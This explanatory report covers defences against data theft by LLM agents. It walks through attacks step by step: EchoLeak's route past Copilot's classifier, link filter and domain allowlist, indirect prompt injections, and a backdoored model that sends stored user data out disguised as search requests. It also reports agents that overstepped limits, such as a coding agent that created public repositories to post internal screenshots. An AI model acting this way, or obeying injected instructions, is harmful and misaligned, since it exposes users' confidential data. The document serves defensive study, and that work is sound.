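# Design requirements for defences against data exfiltration by LLM agents

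## How does an LLM agent come to leak data?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. Companies use agents to save people the work of moving information between these systems. A thief can use the same ability for data exfiltration, which is the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it. An agent that can read confidential files and also communicate outside the organisation can make such a transfer without anyone in the organisation intending it.

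### Instructions and data in one stream

The model only produces text. To use a tool, such as a mailbox search, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and gives the values to run it with, such as a search phrase. Ordinary software around the model recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The model then makes another call or answers the user. A substantial task takes many such rounds.

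Everything the model can draw on is in its context window, the limited span of text it processes at once. An agent's context window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned, such as emails, files and web pages. Software splits all of this text into tokens, pieces often only a few characters long, and the model receives them as one sequence.

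Nothing in the sequence of tokens an LLM processes firmly separates instructions from data. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and the weight a model gives them is only a tendency learned in training. A sentence in an email can therefore affect the model much as a request from the user would.

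Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this problem with an older one, SQL injection. In that attack, a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, so a visitor can type in a command and get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input is added. This works because the database language has a grammar that lets software tell code from data, which natural language lacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably produced one.

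### Injection is not jailbreaking

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for a user, and the agent follows them as if they came from that user. The content may be a web page, a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and the instructions may be placed where software reads them but people do not look.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its maker trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the planted request may look harmless, such as looking up a file, including a picture or opening an address. Even excellent training against dangerous requests gives a model no particular reason to refuse these. Published sources do not always separate the two attacks. Google's security blog treats jailbreaking as the direct form of injection, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy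 and Gujral, 2025) lists a well-known role-play jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection. The distinction matters for data theft because a model's resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence that it will resist a stranger's instructions in an email.

### What the attacker can do

People who disagree about whether a defence works often have different attackers in mind, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. In the threat model they describe as standard, the attacker controls at least one source of content that the agent reads, knows how the system and its defences work, and can revise an attack after it fails. An attack that uses knowledge of the system is an adaptive attack. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) or the enforcement layer, which is software outside the model that checks what the agent may do.

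The threat model treats the system prompt and the user's input as trustworthy. Everything else is untrusted: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, email, the output of other agents and any memory the agent has stored. Trusting the user's input is a simplification, because an attacker can trick a user into pasting hostile text.

The defender has to protect both the confidentiality of whatever the agent can reach, including the system prompt, user records and private documents, and the integrity of consequential actions, so that the agent sends, writes or pays only on proper authority. These are hard to defend separately because exfiltration, a breach of confidentiality, commonly happens through an action that the attacker had no authority to order. Exfiltration also needs an outbound channel, which is any route, intended or not, by which an agent's activity can carry information to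 an outsider.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported a vulnerability it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for it from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and placing relevant passages in the context window. An outsider cannot log in to Copilot but can email an employee, and the attack required no other access. Copilot could not send email itself, as Reddy and Gujral note, so it did not appear to have a way to leak data.

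Microsoft had put several protections between a hostile email and a leak. The first was a classifier, a model meant to recognise injected instructions and keep them away from Copilot. The researchers' email got past it because it read like ordinary correspondence with a person. In the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

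The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. Retrieval placed the email in the context window beside the company's internal documents, with no barrier between them, so text from an outside sender could now direct what happened to internal material. Reddy and Gujral count this as a failure of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. Ravia proposes a new name for it, "LLM scope violation". The software developer Simon Willison saw no need for a new name, arguing that models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from and that the same kind of theft had already turned up in a dozen products.

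The next defence was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the site receives that data when someone opens the link. However, the filter did not recognise every notation for a link, so some got through. With this gap alone, the attack would still have needed the employee to click a link.

Images removed the need for the user to click. When a chat window displays an answer that contains an image, it immediately requests the image from its address, and the request sends any data in that address to the server. Microsoft had anticipated this too, and blocked requests to unknown sites with a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load material. But the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. The browser contacted only that approved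 service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee afterwards, but the researchers got it to leave out their email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or picture.

"Zero-click" therefore means that the victim did nothing beyond normal work. Someone still had to ask Copilot a question, though not about the email, and retrieval and display then ran automatically. According to Ravia, anything in the context window could leak, including the chat history and any file or message that Copilot had fetched.

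These protections failed in different ways. The classifier misclassified a text, as any classifier sometimes will. The link filter and the domain list were fixed rules that covered too little, so the attack needed no clever wording to get past them. A control that works independently of the model's judgement can still let data out if its designers have overlooked a route.

Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Decoder reports that the repair took five months in all, with a first fix in April 2025 and new problems in May. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the previously overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in some circumstances. Stripping links and images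 closes only those channels. Keeping outside mail away from private data is a more fundamental defence, but it makes the assistant less useful, because some of that mail is relevant to employees' questions.

Microsoft said that no customers were affected. It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. However, Cybersecurity Dive reported a statement that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests that another configuration would have been safer.

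### From demonstrations to crime

EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and for some time nearly everything known about prompt injection came from demonstrations. That began to change in 2026, though less than readers of the headlines might think.

Two studies searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Only a small number aimed at stealing data, and those were crude. The example Google gives was a website author's experiment. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the injections. In a slightly larger collection that also drew on other sources, common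 aims were to keep AI systems off a site's content, to detect AI crawlers and to improve somebody's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such instructions work by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

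These figures are only partly reassuring. Both studies searched for known phrasings, so they will have missed unfamiliar ones. Neither covered private email, the route EchoLeak used. The trials also used only what was already on the web, with models that were writing summaries. It is harder to defend an agent against an attacker who has chosen it as a target, knows its tools and can keep trying.

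Criminals have also made live attempts at prompt injection. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported injections on live websites, including the first attempt it had observed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to make coding agents pay for a worthless licence key, and the other promoted an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. When Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 different models, four made the payment. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the email security company Barracuda found phishing messages containing a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for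 the assistant that summarises the inbox. The instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Some of the tools that criminals sell each other are aimed more directly at data theft. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on closed forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Several samples are meant to make an agent hand over spreadsheets, financial records or passwords. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would act on all of them. It also finds that most criminals still prefer to deceive people, because that works. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, quotes Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that the great majority of reporting to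 date has come from research and speculation.

Zscaler, Barracuda and Proofpoint all sell security products and have some interest in raising alarm, which makes Proofpoint's caution more credible. Criminals now use these attacks, but the live campaigns described here mostly aimed at money or favourable treatment, and none of these reports documents a confirmed theft of a victim's data through an agent. Because there is hardly any record of losses, designers for now have to measure their defences against what researchers have shown to be possible.

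In EchoLeak, one assistant had access to private data, read a stranger's text and had a way to send data out. The case leaves open what makes a leak possible in general, whether removing one of those conditions is enough to prevent it, what a defence must therefore do, and what kind of assurance it can give. A defence might offer a guarantee by construction, which is a property that follows from how the system is built, whatever the model outputs, given stated assumptions. Or it might be a behavioural defence, which works only if a model, or a person asked to approve, judges correctly.

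## Which conditions make a leak possible?

Security researchers had reported similar thefts for two years before EchoLeak became public. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 affected products and features, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Willison traces the cases to three conditions, and Meta later based its guidance for developers on them.

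### The lethal trifecta

An agent meets Willison's conditions if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can get into the model's input. The attacker can use this content to instruct the agent to read the private data and send it to them.

EchoLeak met all three conditions, although Copilot had seemed to lack the third because it could not send email. This mistake is easy to make because almost any tool that makes a web request can pass information to whoever receives the request, as Willison points out.

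Users often create the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different makers, and no vendor can then take responsibility for the whole set. A single connector can also create the combination. Willison describes a demonstration by General Analysis against the MCP connector of Supabase, a database service. The database held secret credentials alongside support messages from customers, which were untrusted content. Customers could also read what the agent added to those messages, so the agent could leak the credentials without contacting an outside server.

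Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the conditions. Models cannot dependably distinguish instructions by their source, so products that try to detect injections will catch only some percentage of them. Vendors typically claim to catch 95%, which he calls a failing grade in web security, and elsewhere he says the same of 99%. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 300 tries, the chance is about 95%. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

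*The Economist* suggested that AI engineers copy Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust their iron. Willison rejects the comparison for security. Bad iron fails more or less at random, whereas an attacker searches for the one input that makes the system fail. If the agent has no outbound channel, however, no input can give it one.

This argument shows that a reliable defence cannot depend on the model's judgement, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than the slogan. Removing a condition outright is the simplest defence that avoids relying on that judgement. Willison also points developers to work on constraining agents more finely, including Google DeepMind's CaMeL system. His advice to avoid the combination entirely is for people who assemble tools themselves and cannot rebuild the software around the model.

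Willison thinks the outbound channel is generally the easiest condition to remove. Access to private data is often the reason for using the agent, and untrusted content is hard to exclude because it arrives by so many routes. When researchers showed that a customer's support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor act against its user, Cursor's maker advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison considered this difficult in practice.

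### Meta's Rule of Two

Google's Chromium browser project has had a similar rule since 2019. Its programmers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the idea to agents. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

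- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The main difference from Willison's list is "change state", which covers actions such as deleting a file, altering a record or placing an order. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because his trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can do serious damage without leaking data. The wider wording also helps against theft, since an agent can leak data by changing a record that an outsider can read, as happened in the Supabase case.

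Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail from various senders, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. A spam message could instruct it to forward private mail to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this, each removing one property.

The designer can remove untrustworthy input (the BC configuration) by limiting the bot to mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. The hostile message then never reaches the context window. But the bot can no longer summarise mail from strangers, which was one of its jobs.

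Removing private data (AC) means running the bot without access to anything sensitive, for instance in a test environment. An injection may still succeed, but there is no sensitive data to leak. The drawback is that some agents need private data to be useful, such as an email assistant, which has little purpose without access to email.

In the third design (AB), the bot reads everything but may send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only this version still does most of the original job. Software can enforce a list of trusted recipients whatever the model writes, but a check by a person is a behavioural defence. Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of risks "deterministically", which describes the recipient list much better than the human check.

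An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then makes a one-way switch in which it gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because whatever the agent read on the web is still in its context window. If the agent could communicate again, an instruction planted in that web content could cause it to leak the private data it had since seen.

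Meta says that an agent should not work autonomously if its task needs all three properties and cannot continue in a new session with a fresh context window. At a minimum, the agent needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

The boundary between sessions is unclear because many agents keep notes or memories from one session to the next. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats stored memory as a separate place where hostile instructions can persist. A fresh context window therefore gives an agent a clean start only if nothing written under the influence of untrusted input is loaded into it.

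### Objections to the rule

Willison, who had praised the rule, later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as "safe". He argued that this pair can do harm even without access to private data, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. One of the framework's authors agreed about the label, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". The author also explained that property B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may change state freely, but only in systems that are not sensitive, such as a sealed test environment.

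That answer makes the rule consistent, but the hard part is then deciding which systems matter. It is also hard to decide which data matter. Meta's example of an agent without private data is a web research assistant, and Meta limits its access to private information "beyond the initial prompt". But the prompt itself may be confidential, for example if a lawyer is researching a client's problem or a company is researching a possible takeover. Meta's remedy is to tell users how their data might be shared.

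An inbox is a more basic problem for the rule because it combines untrustworthy input and private data, which the rule treats as things a designer can grant or withhold separately. Most inboxes are full of messages from other people, many of them strangers, and the owner would not want any of them made public. A stranger's email is still untrustworthy a year later, when the agent finds it in a search for background. A filter on senders would therefore have to cover everything the agent retrieves, including old mail, and it could still miss a stranger's text forwarded by a trusted friend.

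Business databases have the same problem. Willison reports an attack on Salesforce's agent, found by Noma Security, in which the hostile text came in through a feature that turns public web form submissions into sales leads. Staff would naturally think of these records as internal data, but anyone could write to them. An agent that works with correspondence or customer records usually has both A and B, so the only one of the three configurations left is the one that restricts what the agent may do and whom it may contact.

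Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or less serious effects of prompt injection such as misinformation in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta concedes that the rule will not suit some uses people want, such as background processes in which stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that oversight agents may eventually take over the approvals, but the design would then rely on a model's judgement in the step meant to compensate for models' weaknesses.

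### A theft built into the model

By definition, an agent can leak data only if it can reach the data and has some route to an outsider. There are at least three ways a leak can happen without untrusted content.

An attacker can tamper with the model itself by training a backdoor into its weights, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such an attack, called Back-Reveal. They assume that the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant, which users then download and run. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from the specialist field. When a user's question contains them, the model reads what the agent has stored about the user and sends it out disguised as a routine search request.

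The researchers tested three open models, with 7, 12 and about 20 billion parameters, in versions for livestreamers, carers of people with Alzheimer's disease and students of AI. The backdoor activated on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing the trigger. On ordinary questions, it activated about 1% of the time when the trigger was a single word and at most 0.3% when it was two or more words. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a user would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

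Two existing filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not prevent the theft. They examined the text of search results, while the stolen data was in the outgoing requests.

These results depend on the victim installing the tampered model and giving it both a memory of personal details and largely unrestricted outbound access. Zhang and Pei argue that this setup is common among people who run open models themselves, but accept that strict limits on outbound connections reduce the exposure. They ran everything in a sandbox with invented user data. Their figures for longer conversations, in which the attacker's server draws out further details, are calculated upper bounds that assume a cooperative user. Matsuoka warns against reading such experiments as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. He also notes that a locally run model with no network access cannot send data out,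 whatever its weights contain.

Counting the model's weights as untrusted content could preserve the trifecta, but every agent that runs a model from a doubtful source would then always meet the untrusted-content condition, and screening its emails and web pages would not help.

### Malicious skills

Many agents can load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with program code, that teach the agent a new task. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports the security company's audit of all 2,857 skills then on offer. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February 2026, Koi's count had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more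 than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

Most of these skills used the old trick of telling the user to install additional software first, which was malware that steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files. The agent mattered mainly because people trusted its marketplace. A few skills were more closely tied to the agent. One posed as a weather tool and sent out the contents of the agent's credentials file.

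Unit 42 explains that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit because, once installed, it has the same permissions as the agent. It can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed skills more widely in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, then analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, deleted projects and other unsuitable entries. Their software flagged at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these, and a pattern associated with data exfiltration in 13.3%.

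Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless programming and merely risky patterns, which their method cannot reliably tell apart, so their figure of a quarter of skills does not mean that a quarter are malicious. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns severe enough to strongly suggest malicious intent. When the researchers checked the software against skills they had labelled by hand, about 13% of its alarms were false and it missed about 18% of the real problems. The true rate of malice could be higher than the survey suggests, because marketplaces may already have deleted many of the worst skills.

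In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat both untrusted data and untrusted tools as sources of danger, and derive formal security properties from the two. They observe that most published defences assume that tools do what they claim to do. The trifecta has the same gap. A skill's written instructions can reasonably count as untrusted content, even though the user chose to install them, but its code doesn't fit that category because it can read a file and open a connection without any decision by the model. A designer might remove every tool the model could use to send a message and still leave the skill's code able to send one.

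### Leaks by mistake

Some leaks happen without an attacker. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a Glow Labs investigation of images that coding agents had published on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Developers had asked the agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts images for code reviews only through a web browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some of them posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. The leaks affected more than 300 organisations. At one manufacturer, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records.

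Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a harmless test project. When the agent found that it could not attach pictures from the private repository, it created a public repository to finish the job it had been given. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

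A security feature can cause the same kind of accident. Claude Code saves a user's standing approvals in a settings file, which can contain passwords or keys, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in related files, old versions and saved conversations. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the machine instead and leaked working passwords. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik describes an OpenClaw agent that posted on an open platform for research by AI agents while apparently having access to internal material.

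Controlled tests suggest that these are more than isolated accidents. In a joint study, the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave three models 12 routine office and customer-service tasks with no attacker present (Baek, Noh et al., 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment.

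In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to everyone who had attended, including people from another company. The notes also recorded that the agent's company was considering suing the other one, which only staff at the agent's company were supposed to see. The agent had been told to contact all the attendees, so the only danger was in what it told each of them.

Good results on one set of tasks did not carry over to another. In Singapore's environment, one model handled data safely in all 60 runs of the tasks Singapore designed, but in only 33 of 55 completed runs of the Korean tasks. Another model scored the runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

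A leak may be possible even when the model behaves correctly. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that when a model properly refuses to reveal a secret in its context window, its other, harmless-looking answers still carry some information about it. An adversary trained to extract such secrets recovered complete US Social Security numbers from agents running two leading models. This was a deliberate attack that required talking to the agents, but it did not require them to obey an instruction to reveal the number.

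### What removing a condition achieves

The trifecta describes thefts in which a stranger's text redirects a model that would otherwise serve its user, and in which the model's tools work as described. Willison's argument holds for those thefts, and removing any one of the conditions is enough to prevent them. A tampered model, a malicious skill or a well-meaning mistake can leak data without a stranger's text.

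The conditions therefore differ in how much protection removing them gives, which the advice to remove any one of them obscures. Excluding untrusted content protects only against injection. Removing the private data or the way out also protects against the other leaks, provided that the restriction applies to everything running with the agent's permissions, including the code inside skills. For example, a rule that let coding agents publish only to the company's own private repositories would have prevented the screenshot leaks, which involved no attacker.

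Most useful agents, however, need some private data and contact with other people, so designers will usually narrow these conditions rather than remove them. A list of trusted recipients would limit where an agent can send data, but it would not have prevented the leak of the meeting notes, because the people from the other company were on the invitation and so would have counted as trusted. To prevent that leak, a defence has to control which information each recipient may receive.

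## How do the conditions become requirements?

A designer who knows what makes a leak possible still has to work out what to build. In 2026 several groups of researchers tried to do this by deriving the properties that a secure agent must have. Qu and colleagues started from the sources of harm and asked what would block each one. Others started by asking who had authorised an action, or what a system needs before it can keep commands separate from data. Many of the properties they arrived at have roots in the computer security of the 1970s.

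### Four properties from two sources of harm

Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. An agent likewise turns a user's request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into operations on files and networks. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes, and a mathematical proof shows that CompCert, a C compiler, meets this standard. Qu and colleagues want a similar standard for agents, under which an agent's actions should faithfully reflect the user's intent. Without one, they argue, each new attack leads to another patch and nobody can tell whether the patches are complete. One weakness of the comparison is that English has no exact rules, like those of C, for what a request means.

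Attacks can be traced to two sources, untrusted data and untrusted tools. Untrusted data can cause harm in three ways. The agent may mistake an instruction in the data for one from its user. The agent may move sensitive data somewhere it should not go. Or the data may sway a decision without containing any instruction, as when a research paper includes praise for itself and the agent reviewing it scores it too highly. Untrusted tools cause harm through hidden code, as the malicious skills on ClawHub did.

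A property then closes each of these four paths:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, meaning one whose identity the system has checked. A user may delegate trust, for instance by telling the agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe's instructions then count within that task.
- **Data flow integrity:** the system must mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, keep the marks from one session to the next, and block any tool call that would take marked data to an unauthorised destination.
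- **Judgment integrity:** untrusted data may inform the agent's decisions but must not distort them.
- **Tool integrity:** every skill, plugin or script must do only what it declares, without reading unrelated files or contacting undeclared servers.

Data flow integrity has to be separate from instruction integrity because an action that the user wanted can still leak data. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file gets the agent to include passwords in the report. The user asked for the email, and it goes to the right person, but that person should not have the passwords.

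Instruction integrity concerns only where an instruction came from. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for ignoring how dangerous the instruction looks. One author reviewed all 45 injection tasks in WASP, a test suite for web agents, and AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in agent tasks and measures both usefulness and security. For every task, the author could describe an ordinary situation in which a real user would ask for the same action. For example, forwarding a login code to an outsider is theft if a stranger's email prompts it, but a user might want to send the code to a trusted partner. The exercise shows that a filter cannot decide from the wording alone whether an action is authorised, though it does not show how often users make such requests.

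### Can anyone check judgment integrity?

Qu and colleagues give judgment integrity a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the decision it reaches, such as a review score. An attacker adds some material δ to the data, which produces *d* ⊕ δ. The material is "task-irrelevant" if a correct reasoner would reach the same answer with or without it. Judgment integrity requires that for every task-irrelevant δ,

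*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Nobody can verify this property for a working agent, because it must hold for every irrelevant text that an attacker could write. Checking whether a text is irrelevant also requires knowing the correct answer, which is what the user wanted the agent to find. Researchers can still look for violations in cases with known answers, for example by adding boasts to papers and seeing whether the scores change, but finding none doesn't prove that the property holds.

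The equality is an awkward standard for two other reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical data may produce different scores with no attacker involved. An agent that accepted every paper would also satisfy the equality, despite judging badly.

Qu and colleagues accept that judgment integrity is the least developed of their properties. A designer can keep untrusted data away from the choice of tool, but an agent that reviews a paper has to read it. They reply to critics who find the property too vague that naming it exposes a gap in existing defences. That is a good reason to study the property, but a customer or auditor could not use it as a test that a product must pass.

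### Are the four properties enough?

The argument that these four properties are sufficient starts from the three things an agent can do at each step: reason about data, construct an action, or execute one. Judgment integrity prevents an attacker from corrupting the reasoning. When constructing an action, the agent could choose a tool call that the user did not intend, which instruction integrity rules out, or fill in values that should not leave the system, which data flow integrity rules out. Tool integrity prevents a tool from doing something undeclared during execution. If every step is one of these three operations and the properties protect each of them, an attacker has no stage left to exploit.

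The list of operations omits the agent's answer to its user. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, without a tool call to send it. Qu and colleagues word data flow integrity as a rule about the values in tool calls, so, read literally, it would have missed that leak. The rule can easily be extended to cover answers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by most of the group that examined the 45 tasks, defines an action as either a tool call or a message to the user.

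A tampered model is a harder case, because it is neither untrusted data nor an untrusted tool. In the Back-Reveal attack, the trigger was in the user's question. The formula for judgment integrity varies only the data, so a model with this backdoor could satisfy it. The other properties would still forbid the theft, since no user had asked for the search request that carried the stored personal details to an outside server. They would also forbid many accidental leaks, which fall outside the derivation because Qu and colleagues set out to cover only harm from attacks.

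The derivation also takes the user's intent as its standard, which is little help if the user is the one trying to steal the data. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

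### A rival list

Siu and colleagues define four properties of their own. Task alignment requires an authorised overall goal, and action alignment requires each action to serve that goal. Source authorisation requires commands to come from authenticated sources. Data isolation requires every transfer of information to be allowed by a map of who may send what to whom. Data isolation must hold over time as well as between people. In an example from their later paper, a legal assistant learns the sealed identity of a witness on Monday and mentions it to a lawyer on another case on Friday.

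Their formal definition calls an action secure if it meets all four conditions. An action meets the source authorisation condition if every source behind it is authenticated or if it serves the user's task. But the action alignment condition already requires the action to serve the user's task, so any action that meets it also meets the source authorisation condition, which therefore excludes no further actions.

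One of Siu and colleagues' own examples shows the consequence. A user tells an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe website contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. Paying serves the task, but they count this as a violation because only the user may choose the card. Their formula would nevertheless allow it. They had a good reason to include the alternative, since an agent that follows a recipe has to take some instructions from a stranger. Qu and colleagues' rule about delegated trust handles this better, but someone still has to decide how far the delegation goes, including whether it covers the choice of card.

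Checking these properties would require knowing which inputs caused an action and whether the action serves the user's goal. Siu and colleagues represent this knowledge with "oracle functions", idealised components that may have no perfect implementation. In practice, a designer may use a second model to judge whether an action serves the goal, which makes that part of the defence behavioural.

Each list includes requirements that the other lacks. Qu and colleagues object that their rivals trust the tools and leave out manipulated judgement. Siu and colleagues explicitly address hostile users and agents that change their goals unprompted. The lists overlap most on the two requirements most directly related to theft: the agent must not obey commands in a stranger's text, and data must not go to people who have no right to it.

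### Separating commands from data

A system can enforce instruction integrity only if it knows which text came from the user. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, set out what this takes. They define command-data separation as a function, run by trusted software, that classifies each input as a command or as data and meets three conditions:

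- **Unforgeable:** the classification depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed feature of how the system represents the input, and never on an interpretation of its content.
- **Checkable before execution:** the system can verify the classification before it acts, and an attacker's input cannot change it.
- **Not bypassable:** no input classified as data can set off an operation reserved for commands.

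The classification relies on provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, kept outside the text. Bhattarai and Vu require each piece of input to carry a tag showing its origin, and a component outside the model to verify the tag. An email that claims to come from the administrator is then still tagged as an email. Computer processors already work this way when they look up whether a region of memory may contain runnable code instead of guessing from the bytes stored there. Bhattarai and Vu use a theorem to argue that training alone cannot provide such a separation.

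The proposed Trinity Defense Architecture has three parts. In **action governance**, the model cannot call privileged tools directly and instead proposes an action from a finite list. A program with no model in it then checks the proposal against a policy, and another program turns approved proposals into tool calls. **Information-flow control** attaches labels such as "untrusted", "internal" and "confidential" to data, and blocks transfers to less trusted destinations unless an explicit, recorded step releases the data. **Privilege separation** divides the agent into a planner, which reads untrusted content but cannot run privileged tools, and a worker, which runs approved actions but sees only labelled summaries or extracted fields from that content.

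Bhattarai and Vu illustrate the design with a research assistant that retrieves a PDF containing hidden text. The text tricks the planner into proposing an email that contains a secret key. The checking program blocks the email because the key comes from a confidential source and nobody has authorised its release. The design requires the key's confidentiality label to stay attached while the model writes the email, but it doesn't rely on the model noticing the attack.

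It also needs a good policy. One of their sample rules stops the agent from reading confidential data if its most recent input was untrusted, unless the user confirms. But hostile text stays in the context window after newer input arrives, so a rule about the most recent input can stop applying too early. Meta's one-way switch avoids this problem.

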